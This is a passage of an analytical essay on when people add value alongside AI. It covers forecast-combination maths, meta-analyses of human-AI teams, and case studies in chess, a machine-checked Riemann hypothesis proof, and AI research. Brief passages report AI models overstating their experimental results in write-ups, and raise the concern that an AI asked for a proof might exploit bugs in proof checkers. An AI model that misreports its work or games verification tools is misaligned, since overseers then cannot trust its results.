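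Their reasoning also applies to a person and an AI system that estimate the same number, such as next month's sales. Suppose that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The person's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of $s_H$, the AI's have a spread of $s_A$, and the error correlation is $r$. If the joint estimate gives the person's guess a weight of $w$ and the AI's guess the remaining $1-w$, the squared spread of its errors is

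$$s^2 = w^2 s_H^2 + (1-w)^2 s_A^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_A s_H$$

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight that makes the spread as small as possible:

$$w^* = \frac{s_A^2 - r\,s_A s_H}{s_A^2 + s_H^2 - 2r\,s_A s_H}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the squared spread of the gap between the two guesses, so it is positive whenever they sometimes differ. The person's best weight is therefore positive only when the top is, which means

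$$r < \frac{s_A}{s_H}$$

The quantity $r\,s_A s_H$ measures how much error the AI and the person share. The person gets a positive weight only if the AI makes errors beyond the shared ones, because a second opinion can offset only those errors.

Suppose the person's spread stays at 10 and the correlation at 0.4 while the AI improves.

| AI's error spread | Person's best weight | Joint error spread |
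|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 1.95 |

When the person and the AI are equally good, giving them equal weight cuts the spread by 16 percent. When the AI's spread is 6, adding the person cuts it by only about 2 percent, and when it is 4, the AI does just as well alone.

The negative weight in the last row means that the best estimate moves slightly away from the person's guess. If the AI guesses 100 and the person guesses 120, the best joint estimate is about 99. This happens because the person makes the same mistakes as the AI but exaggerates them. On average, when the AI is 2 too high, the person is 4 too high. A guess from the person that is well above the AI's is still informative, because it is a sign that the AI's guess is also a little too high.

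As the AI improves, adding a person eventually stops helping unless human errors become less correlated with the AI's. When the spread of the AI's errors falls from 6 to 4 to 2, the correlation has to stay below 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.2. Whether the correlation falls enough depends on which errors the engineers remove. If they remove odd mistakes that any person would have caught, the person becomes less useful, because the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that people also make. If they remove those shared mistakes instead, the person can still catch many of the rest.

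If the person's errors were completely unrelated to the AI's, the person would always deserve some weight, but it could be tiny. With a correlation of 0 and an AI spread of 1, the person's best weight is about 1 percent, and the joint spread is 0.995. This improvement counts as complementarity, but it would matter only where the stakes were very high. In practice, forecasters' errors are almost always positively correlated, often highly so, according to *Combining Forecasts*, a review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.

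The formula assumes that the same weight applies to every case and that somebody knows the spreads and the correlation. A person who deserves no weight on average may still deserve a lot of weight on a type of case that everyone can recognise in advance.

### How far human and machine errors go together

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated the correlation between people's and AI networks' confidence in image recognition. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 1,200 photographs, distorted to four different degrees, into 16 categories such as bear, oven and bicycle. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers and confidence of pairs made up of two people, two networks or one of each. The correlation between underlying confidence scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, compared with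 about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks.

They also set a strict test for the mixed pair, which had to beat both two people and two networks. As in the replacement test, the person had to add more than a second network would. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. The person could be somewhat less accurate than the network and still be the better addition, but only within a fairly narrow range, which would have been wider, though still limited, with a correlation of zero. The networks were designs from the 2010s, so a person who was a useful addition to them may be well outside the range for current systems.

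*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 for ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events.

The ForecastBench number is questionable. The raw human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that results from answering "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question. Forecasters' errors will also be somewhat correlated whenever the outcome is partly chance. Two forecasters who both give an event a 70 percent probability will both be off by 30 points if it happens and by 70 if it doesn't, even if nobody could have known more.

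Byun and Wilder tried to make the models' errors more independent by changing their instructions, for example by asking them to argue against the obvious view or to predict and correct human mistakes. The correlation became negative in only one case, when the models took a contrarian view of the social science experiments. The models' own forecasts got worse, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced the error by about 6 percent, compared with about 3 percent before.

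Their theory concerns a person who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. If the two tend to err in opposite directions and the AI's answers have at least some known connection with the truth, moving the person's answer slightly towards the AI's is guaranteed to improve it on average. If they tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the AI is accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the shared error. Similarly, two equally accurate safety reviewers would add little to each other if they missed the same problems. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes this point about any two sources.

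A person can do better with a less accurate AI if they know when to trust it. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time on any kind of question, and an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If the AI's confidence is the same for every answer, the person should always accept its answers, and the pair gets 80 right. Suppose a second AI gets only 75 right, but its confidence is low on exactly the 25 it gets wrong. The person can answer those 25 instead and get 15 right, so the pair gets 90.

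Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence more clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They confirmed this in an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of moving dot was most common. The advantage disappears when the person is only guessing, because it is then best to always defer to the AI.

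### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor reads an X-ray and suspects pneumonia. An AI system that has analysed the same X-ray agrees. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation, they count the X-ray twice and become too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect.

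In the model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues to an unknown quantity, and each averages the clues they have. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who accounted for the overlap perfectly would always gain from the AI's advice, but one who ignores it may do worse with the AI than either would alone.

Suppose the person has ten clues and background knowledge worth another ten. The model's formulas then give these results:

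| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | AI has up to 21 clues | AI has 22 or more |
| 60% | AI has fewer than 4 | AI has 5 to 12 | AI has 13 or more |
| 80% | AI has fewer than 10 | Never | AI has more than 10 |

If there is any overlap, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to depend mainly on the field of work and to stay about the same across generations of AI, as long as the AI gets its information from the same sources. New sensors, or people who look for evidence the AI doesn't have access to, would change it. Their model is theoretical, and they have not yet measured the overlap in any real field.

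Amin and colleagues conclude that people should learn to use AI better and that developers should train AI to predict what people miss. Both would help, but their own formulas show that the benefit can be small. With an overlap of 60 percent and an AI with 15 clues, the expected squared error is 0.433 for the person with AI, 0.400 for the AI alone, and 0.397 for a person who combines the two opinions perfectly, on a scale where someone with only background knowledge has an error of 1. Better training would therefore remove the whole loss from adding a person, but improve on the AI alone by less than 1 percent.

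### What the experiments found

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone have twice pooled the experimental evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in standard deviations:

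$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

The effect size *g* includes a small correction to avoid exaggerated results in small samples. If people average 75 with AI and 70 without it, and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The second analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

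| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370, from 106 experiments | 171, from 54 experiments |

In both analyses, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The result was no better with generative AI, though the two estimates are too uncertain to show that it was worse.

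In the 2024 analysis, the results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = +0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments showed both patterns, using the same design and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. In the judgement task mentioned earlier, spotting fake hotel reviews, people working with the AI were 69 percent accurate. In bird identification, people who were 81 percent accurate alone reached 90 percent with the AI's help.

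Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The same pattern could arise if people simply give their own view a fixed weight. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied. Suppose they always give their own view 70 percent of the weight, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the AI's. A person with an error spread of 8 and an AI with a spread of 10 then reach a joint spread of about 7.3, which is better than either alone. If the person's spread is 10 and the AI's is 8, the joint spread is about 8.3, which is worse than the AI alone. The right weight would have given about 7.3 in both cases.

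Performance fell when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) and seemed to rise when they created something open-ended (+0.19), although the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 85 percent of the results involved choosing from fixed options. Performance may be improving, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

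The update relied on AI at nearly every stage. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers that looked relevant and extracted 1,955 results. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and a model from another company did the same. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results it checked. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check rather than a formal study of reliability.

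A bigger problem is that only 54 of the update's 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these may not be typical. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems in them are probably well behind those of late 2026. The experiments also vary so much that their average result is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

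### Whether better collaboration would remove the losses

In reply to the 2024 analysis, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to overrule the AI.

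They went back to all 74 papers and found such feedback in only ten. Results with feedback averaged +0.12 relative to the better performer, and results without it averaged −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its plausible range is −0.18 to +0.48. No study in the set gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the ten papers may differ in other ways. In three studies with detailed data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than them, provided they had useful signals to learn from. But learning to follow the AI only brings people up to its level. To beat it, they also have to learn when not to follow it, and be right often enough when they don't.

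Berger and colleagues are surely right that poor collaboration causes the losses. A pair can always ignore its weaker member, so the best way of combining their judgements is never worse than the better of the two alone. A negative *g* therefore shows only that the pair combined its judgements badly, and the person may still have had something to add. A better design would lift the pair above the AI only if the person knows something the AI doesn't or makes different mistakes.

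Researchers can test whether adding a person improves on the AI alone by combining their separate judgements with a formula, so that people can't overreact to the AI or ignore it. The pair's accuracy then also depends on the formula. In the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the simplest formula gave human-AI pairs an accuracy of 64 percent on the most distorted pictures. A formula that accounted for both partners' confidence and typical mistakes reached 75 percent with the same judgements.

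Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found that a weaker partner can contribute in this way. They combined forecasts from four language models with existing forecasts, mostly from prediction markets and crowds of people, on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. The best model's error was about 25 percent higher than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the models' forecasts reduced the error by 3.35 percent. The AI was the weaker partner in this study, but the mathematics is the same when the person is weaker.

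When a model saw the existing forecast before giving its own, its contribution fell by about half. The same may well happen with people, which is a good reason to ask for their view before showing them the AI's.

Other combinations brought no gain. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a market alone scored 0.176, where lower is better, and a mixture that gave the market 80 percent of the weight and four models the rest scored 0.179. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a contest to predict the success of business ventures, combining the best human expert with the best model did worse than the model alone. The partners never interacted, so poor interaction can't explain these failures. Poor weights might explain them, since both studies used simple rules to combine the predictions, and giving the weaker partner a smaller share might have helped a little.

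Poor design probably explains most of why human-AI pairs do worse than the AI alone, but much less of why they fail to outperform it. Matching the AI's performance would be worthwhile wherever a person has to make the final decision. It would not show that the person is part of the locus of intelligence, because a person can also match the AI by deferring to it every time.

Dividing the work may be more promising than improving advice. In the formula and most of the experiments, the person and the AI answer the same question, so the final answer has to be one of theirs or a compromise between them. The 2026 update found better results when the two handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because experiments with divided work may differ in other ways. Only three experiments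 in their 2024 analysis had fixed the division in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 in those three was too uncertain to rely on.

Dividing a task between a person and an AI works when each is better at some part of it and somebody assigns the parts correctly. An analyst might interview customers while an AI goes through the sales figures, so neither has to average their judgement with the other's. This beats the AI alone as long as the analyst interviews customers better than the AI could.

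## How the human share changed in chess, mathematics and AI research

Chess players, mathematicians and AI researchers have all shared their work with machines that kept improving. The removal test measures how much worse the result would be without the person. Its outcome differs in each field, and in chess it has changed within one generation of players.

### Chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the assisted match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he attributed the result to the engines, which he said had cancelled his advantage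 in calculating tactics. Six games can't prove that, but a closer match is what one would expect when both players have the same help with calculation.

No engine played alone in León, so we can't tell from that match what the grandmasters added. A 2005 freestyle tournament on the website Playchess is more useful because it allowed any mix of people and computers. Chess players call a person and an engine playing as a team a centaur. By Kasparov's account, the centaurs dominated even the strongest computers, and the purpose-built chess machine Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

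The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with ratings of 1685 and 1398. Grandmasters usually have 2500 or more. Under the Elo system that chess uses, a player whose rating is $d$ points higher than the opponent's should on average score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half. Without computers, a player rated 1685 would therefore score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500. Cramton and Stephen beat grandmasters who had engines too. Kasparov put this down to how well they ran their three computers, and in particular to their skill at getting the engines to look deeply into the right positions.

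So the people still mattered in 2005, but their chess skill mattered much less than it had in 1998. They contributed a way of dividing attention among engines, and a programmer can program much of that method. The evidence is well known but limited. It comes from one tournament, in which the teams played few games on different hardware, and nobody tested Cramton and Stephen's computers without them.

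It is hard to say when the human contribution ended. The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in *Average Is Over* (2013), but wrote on his blog the same year that freestyle chess might be nearing a turning point. A widely repeated tally from a 2014 freestyle event gives centaurs 53 wins and engines alone 42, but it doesn't show who played whom or on what machines. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. It won 28 games of a 100-game match against the engine Stockfish and drew the other 72.

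Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, is the main place where human-engine teams still compete, because its international federation allows engines. In recent finals of its world championship, more than four games in five have ended in draws. This doesn't prove that the human adds nothing, though people often cite it as proof. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so two nearly perfect players will draw whether or not the humans contribute. And since both sides have an engine and a person, the draws show only that neither person adds enough to beat the other.

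A proper removal test would match a centaur against the same engine on the same hardware. Suppose the centaur won 2 games of 100 and drew 98. By the Elo formula, that 51 percent score corresponds to an advantage of only about 7 points. It could also be luck, since a given side would win both decisive games a quarter of the time if the opponents were equal. Five wins and no losses would be more convincing, because the chance of a given side winning all five decisive games would be about 3 percent. But at the same rate of wins, that would take 250 games, and a correspondence game can last more than a year. The best guess is that people still added something for a decade or so after Deep Blue, and that a person now adds very little to a top engine, perhaps nothing.

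That decade is a poor guide to other fields. The rules of chess are fixed, both players see the whole board, and every game has an undisputed result, so an engine can learn by playing itself millions of times without being told which moves were good. No one has to decide what counts as winning or explain a move. These features should make people easier to replace in chess than in most work. But draws limit how well anyone can do, which hides small human contributions that might be worth a lot in a field without such a limit.

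### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, as in chess, a computer can now judge whether an attempt succeeded. But someone has to find the steps that lead to a proof, and the possible steps aren't limited by a board as they are in chess.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It says that the zeros of a certain function, leaving aside some trivial ones, all lie on a single line, and it matters because those zeros control how the prime numbers are spread. There is a standard estimate, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, of how many primes to expect up to $x$. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the actual count $\pi(x)$ satisfies

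$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \quad \text{for } x \ge 2657$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate can be wrong by at most 1.1 million or so.

In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of its model Claude to attempt the problem. It failed, but according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, it raised the best lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week before.

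On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude. His four-page note is unusually specific about who did what. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge recalling that he had secretly planned since his student days to work on this problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account of the work. In it, he and Claude tried, at his direction, to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler problem of the same kind. He then guided them to the right full-size counterpart of that problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

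Alpöge gives one example of what Claude supplied. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that are zero several times over at the same point, as $(x-3)^5$ is at 3. This repetition, called multiplicity, has no obvious equivalent among the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected that line alone to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and wrote that there were tens of such moments.

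Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reads Alpöge's note as crediting Claude with the idea of using a chain. But Alpöge writes that the toy setting "led us" to chains, and attributes only the length to Claude. On either reading, Claude did a large share of the inventive work as well as the labour. Maier also reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

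Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, thinks current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge, and argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. The August attempt gives him some support, because Claude tried the same problem with much less guidance and got a lesser result. The comparison is rough, though, because Alpöge's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, starts with an OpenAI result on Stepanov's method that did not exist in August. The model may also have changed. Alpöge's guidance shows that he contributed, but it doesn't show that the work would have failed without him. Nobody has published an attempt in which Claude starts from the October result by itself.

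The replacement test is even harder to apply to Alpöge's contribution. Very few people could have replaced him, but another AI system might have, if instructed to look for simpler versions of the problem and carry their ideas over. The effect of removing Claude is easier to judge. Alpöge has yet to master large parts of the finished argument, so he could hardly have found it alone in the 41 days his timeline covers.

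All of this relies on one man's account of his own work. He works for Anthropic and published the account the day after the company's stock-market debut, when it had a reason to welcome a story that makes Claude look good. He says the cynical reading of the timing is false. He also gave up credit for the most famous theorem of the century, which few people do lightly, and that counts in his favour.

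### A proof nobody had read

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments. He withheld a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculated that reading the code at an ordinary pace would take more than 13 working years. Nanoda, an independent checking program, checked the proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

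A day after the announcement the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things they had to establish:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
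2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. Every step follows from the one before. Several checkers confirmed this, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

People had to read and understand only the first item, which is short. They could leave the rest to programs, and AI did much of the work of running those programs, since Sutherland used Claude Code for the checks. The verdict comes from the checkers, which anyone can run again, so using one Claude product to check another's work does not make the result circular.

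People no longer have to read a proof to know that it is valid, but they still have to check that it proves the intended theorem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that of 290 machine-checked files in a large OpenAI release that October, about 38 did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Lean would still accept such a file, because the proof in it can be a valid proof of a different statement.

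People also build the checkers. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that after AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, researchers found a burst of them in Lean's core and other proof checkers. Some wondered whether an AI asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but he had just written one of the two formally verified checkers when the Riemann proof came out.

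### Digestion and understanding

Mathematicians have the certificate, but as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London put it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Before this happened, Terence Tao had argued in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that mathematicians put too much emphasis on being first to prove something and too little on what he calls proof digestion, which means explaining a proof, refereeing it, publishing it and finally finding the right proof to replace the first one. He considers that last step the most valuable. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the main passage. Rewarding whoever produced a proof made sense when proofs were scarce, but AI is making them abundant.

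In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further, arguing that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. They reason that a proof normally gives a mathematician grounds for belief that don't depend on anyone's word, because in principle the mathematician can go through it and see why the theorem holds. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because several programs accepted it is trusting the programs, however trustworthy they are. A year before the proof existed, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg similarly said that a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis would not count as a proof for him.

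They are right that something is missing, though it seems odd to conclude that the hypothesis remains unproved. Cutts's comparison with natural science helps show why, since an astronomer trusts a telescope without having ground the lens. Their argument about what mathematics is for is more useful. If the goal includes human understanding, a result that no person understands is unfinished, so people can't drop out of the process entirely. But readers don't necessarily contribute. A student who finally understands a theorem gains a great deal without improving the explanation. Digestion keeps people in the locus of intelligence only if they are better at it than the AI, or at least add to what the AI does.

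The evidence here is mixed and changing quickly. Tao called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that the more complex a statement is, the more likely AI is to prove it differently from people, often by working from the foundations where a mathematician would cite a known shortcut. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) expects automatic explanation to be much harder than automatic translation into formal code, because a good explanation depends on the reader.

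Within days of the announcement, however, AI was doing much of the work of shortening and explaining the proof. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines, roughly a fifty-eighth of its length, and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 164-page guide ready one day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the longer guide as reducing the hypothesis to thirteen others and proving none of them outright, so it outlines the argument but leaves out the hardest parts.

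The refereeing was more impressive. Alessandro Masullo had announced a separate 940-page proof, which he described as far from ready. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the proof depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis it was meant to prove. A journal would probably have taken years to do this. Nobody has reported how the people and the agents divided the work, so we can't tell how well the agents would have done alone.

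In each of these projects, a person chose what to explain or check and for whom, and an AI did most of the drafting. A removal test for digestion would compare two groups of readers studying the same proof, one using a guide written with a mathematician's direction and the other using a guide written without it, to see which readers could use the proof's ideas on a new problem. This experiment would be fairly inexpensive, and we would learn more from it about the future of mathematicians than from further debate about the word "proof".

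### AI research

AI research is closer to ordinary science than chess or mathematics is. Researchers can test whether a change improves a model, but no program can certify that their question was worth asking or that their conclusions follow from the results.

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model included figures on the lab's own use of AI. According to the summary in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

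These numbers are consistent if writing code and deciding what it should do are treated as separate jobs. An engineer may type almost nothing and still redirect the agent four times before a change is fit to use. But the removal test requires measuring what would be lost without the engineers, and the 88 percent measures only their involvement. Some of their interventions probably rescued changes that would have failed. Others may have been matters of taste, or habitual checks that made no difference. The report would need to include how changes turn out when engineers don't intervene.

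Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. If AI took over most of the coding in five months and the pace of research hardly changed, coding was probably not what held the research back.

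In an interview on 29 November, by contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because The News International describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. That is close to Weston and Foerster's co-improvement, in which people stay in the process. AI's help could also have become more valuable in the weeks after the report. Still, the report is better evidence for the period up to October, because it includes measurements and the interview apparently did not, and because the head of a lab has an incentive to describe its progress as self-sustaining.

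Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came closer to testing what is lost when humans are removed in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It took a training method that human researchers had recently invented and asked AI models that had never seen it to find something as good, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

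This comparison is slightly biased against the models because Epoch picked a human idea that had worked and left out the many researchers who spent the same months on ideas that failed. A typical human team with the same budget might not have reached 15 percent either. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. Repeating the test requires a new discovery that no model has been exposed to.

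*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. Those researchers then judged the results and rejected both. Two questions is a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a rival answer harshly. But the pattern matches DeepMind's, in that the agents could do the engineering but fell short on the judgement needed to turn experiments into a finding.

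AI research also lacks the automatic check that made the Riemann proof acceptable. If Claude had overstated its result in November, Lean would have rejected it within hours, but when a model overstates the result of an experiment, a person has to notice. Marcus argues more broadly that Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more built over many years, have few counterparts in other fields, so success in mathematics may not carry over to biology or business.

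### What people still supply

| | Chess | Mathematics | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | The rules fix it | People, often from public lists | People |
| Direction | Little or nothing | The early route to the Riemann proof | Repeated guidance on most code changes |
| Checking | The result of the game | The statement and the tools | Whether the findings hold up |
| Explanation | Not needed to win | People direct, AI drafts | People correct overstated write-ups |
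| Access to the physical world | Not needed | Not needed | Chips, power and buildings |

The human share of checking has shrunk the most, but only in mathematics. The evidence is a theorem that experts accepted within a day without reading its proof. Nothing similar has happened in AI research.

People's share of direction is shrinking too, starting with the later stages of a project. Alpöge steered until the setting was right, and then mostly watched. At DeepMind, about one code change in eight now goes through without repeated help from a person. Choosing a problem and a method, early in a project, still seems valuable enough to fight over. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one.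 Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

The value of choosing the problem varies widely, though it seems the safest human contribution. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than a century, so choosing it took ambition but no special insight. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, contributed more in July when he suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, who disproved it with Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. But that conjecture was also decades old and well known. Where a field keeps a list of open problems, an AI can work through it. People add most where no list exists, but neither Epoch nor Kirgis and colleagues tested this, because people supplied the question in both studies.

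King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still ranks people above machines at telling important questions from merely tractable ones, at physical grounding, and at the unwritten skills of the laboratory. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but King has spent decades trying to automate these abilities. His robot Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, and ran those experiments with laboratory machinery. A second robot, Eve, screened compounds for new drugs and used each round of results to choose what to test next. Laboratories that work this way have since spread through chemistry, materials science and biology, so the human share of physical work is shrinking too, but only in the kinds of experiment that someone has built a machine to do.

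## Whether collectives will keep needing people, and whether setting the goals is enough

As AI takes over more steps of a project, the steps left to people take up more of the time. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the size of the effect. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $N$ times as fast as before, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

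$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and a tenth of the work still needs a person.

| AI's speed on the other nine tenths | Total hours | Overall speed-up | Person's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 times as fast | 28 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 20 times as fast | 14.5 | 6.9 | 69% |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 | 9.2 | 92% |

However fast the AI gets, the project still takes at least ten hours, so the person's time becomes the firm's scarcest resource. That scarcity may help the person, but it also gives the firm a reason to automate their work. Once the AI works at 20 times the old speed, making it infinitely fast would save 4.5 hours, while having it also do the person's tenth of the work at 20 times the old speed would save 9.5.

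The firm might even accept worse work. Without the person, a project takes 5 hours, so the firm can run 2.9 projects in the time one used to take. It gains if each is worth more than about 34 percent of a project done with a person, provided that bad results are easy to spot and discard. That condition often holds for software with good tests but not for bridges.

The human share of the work, here a tenth, is an input to Amdahl's law. Economists and AI researchers have since built models of what determines that share and whether it will last.

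### Decisions the AI cannot predict

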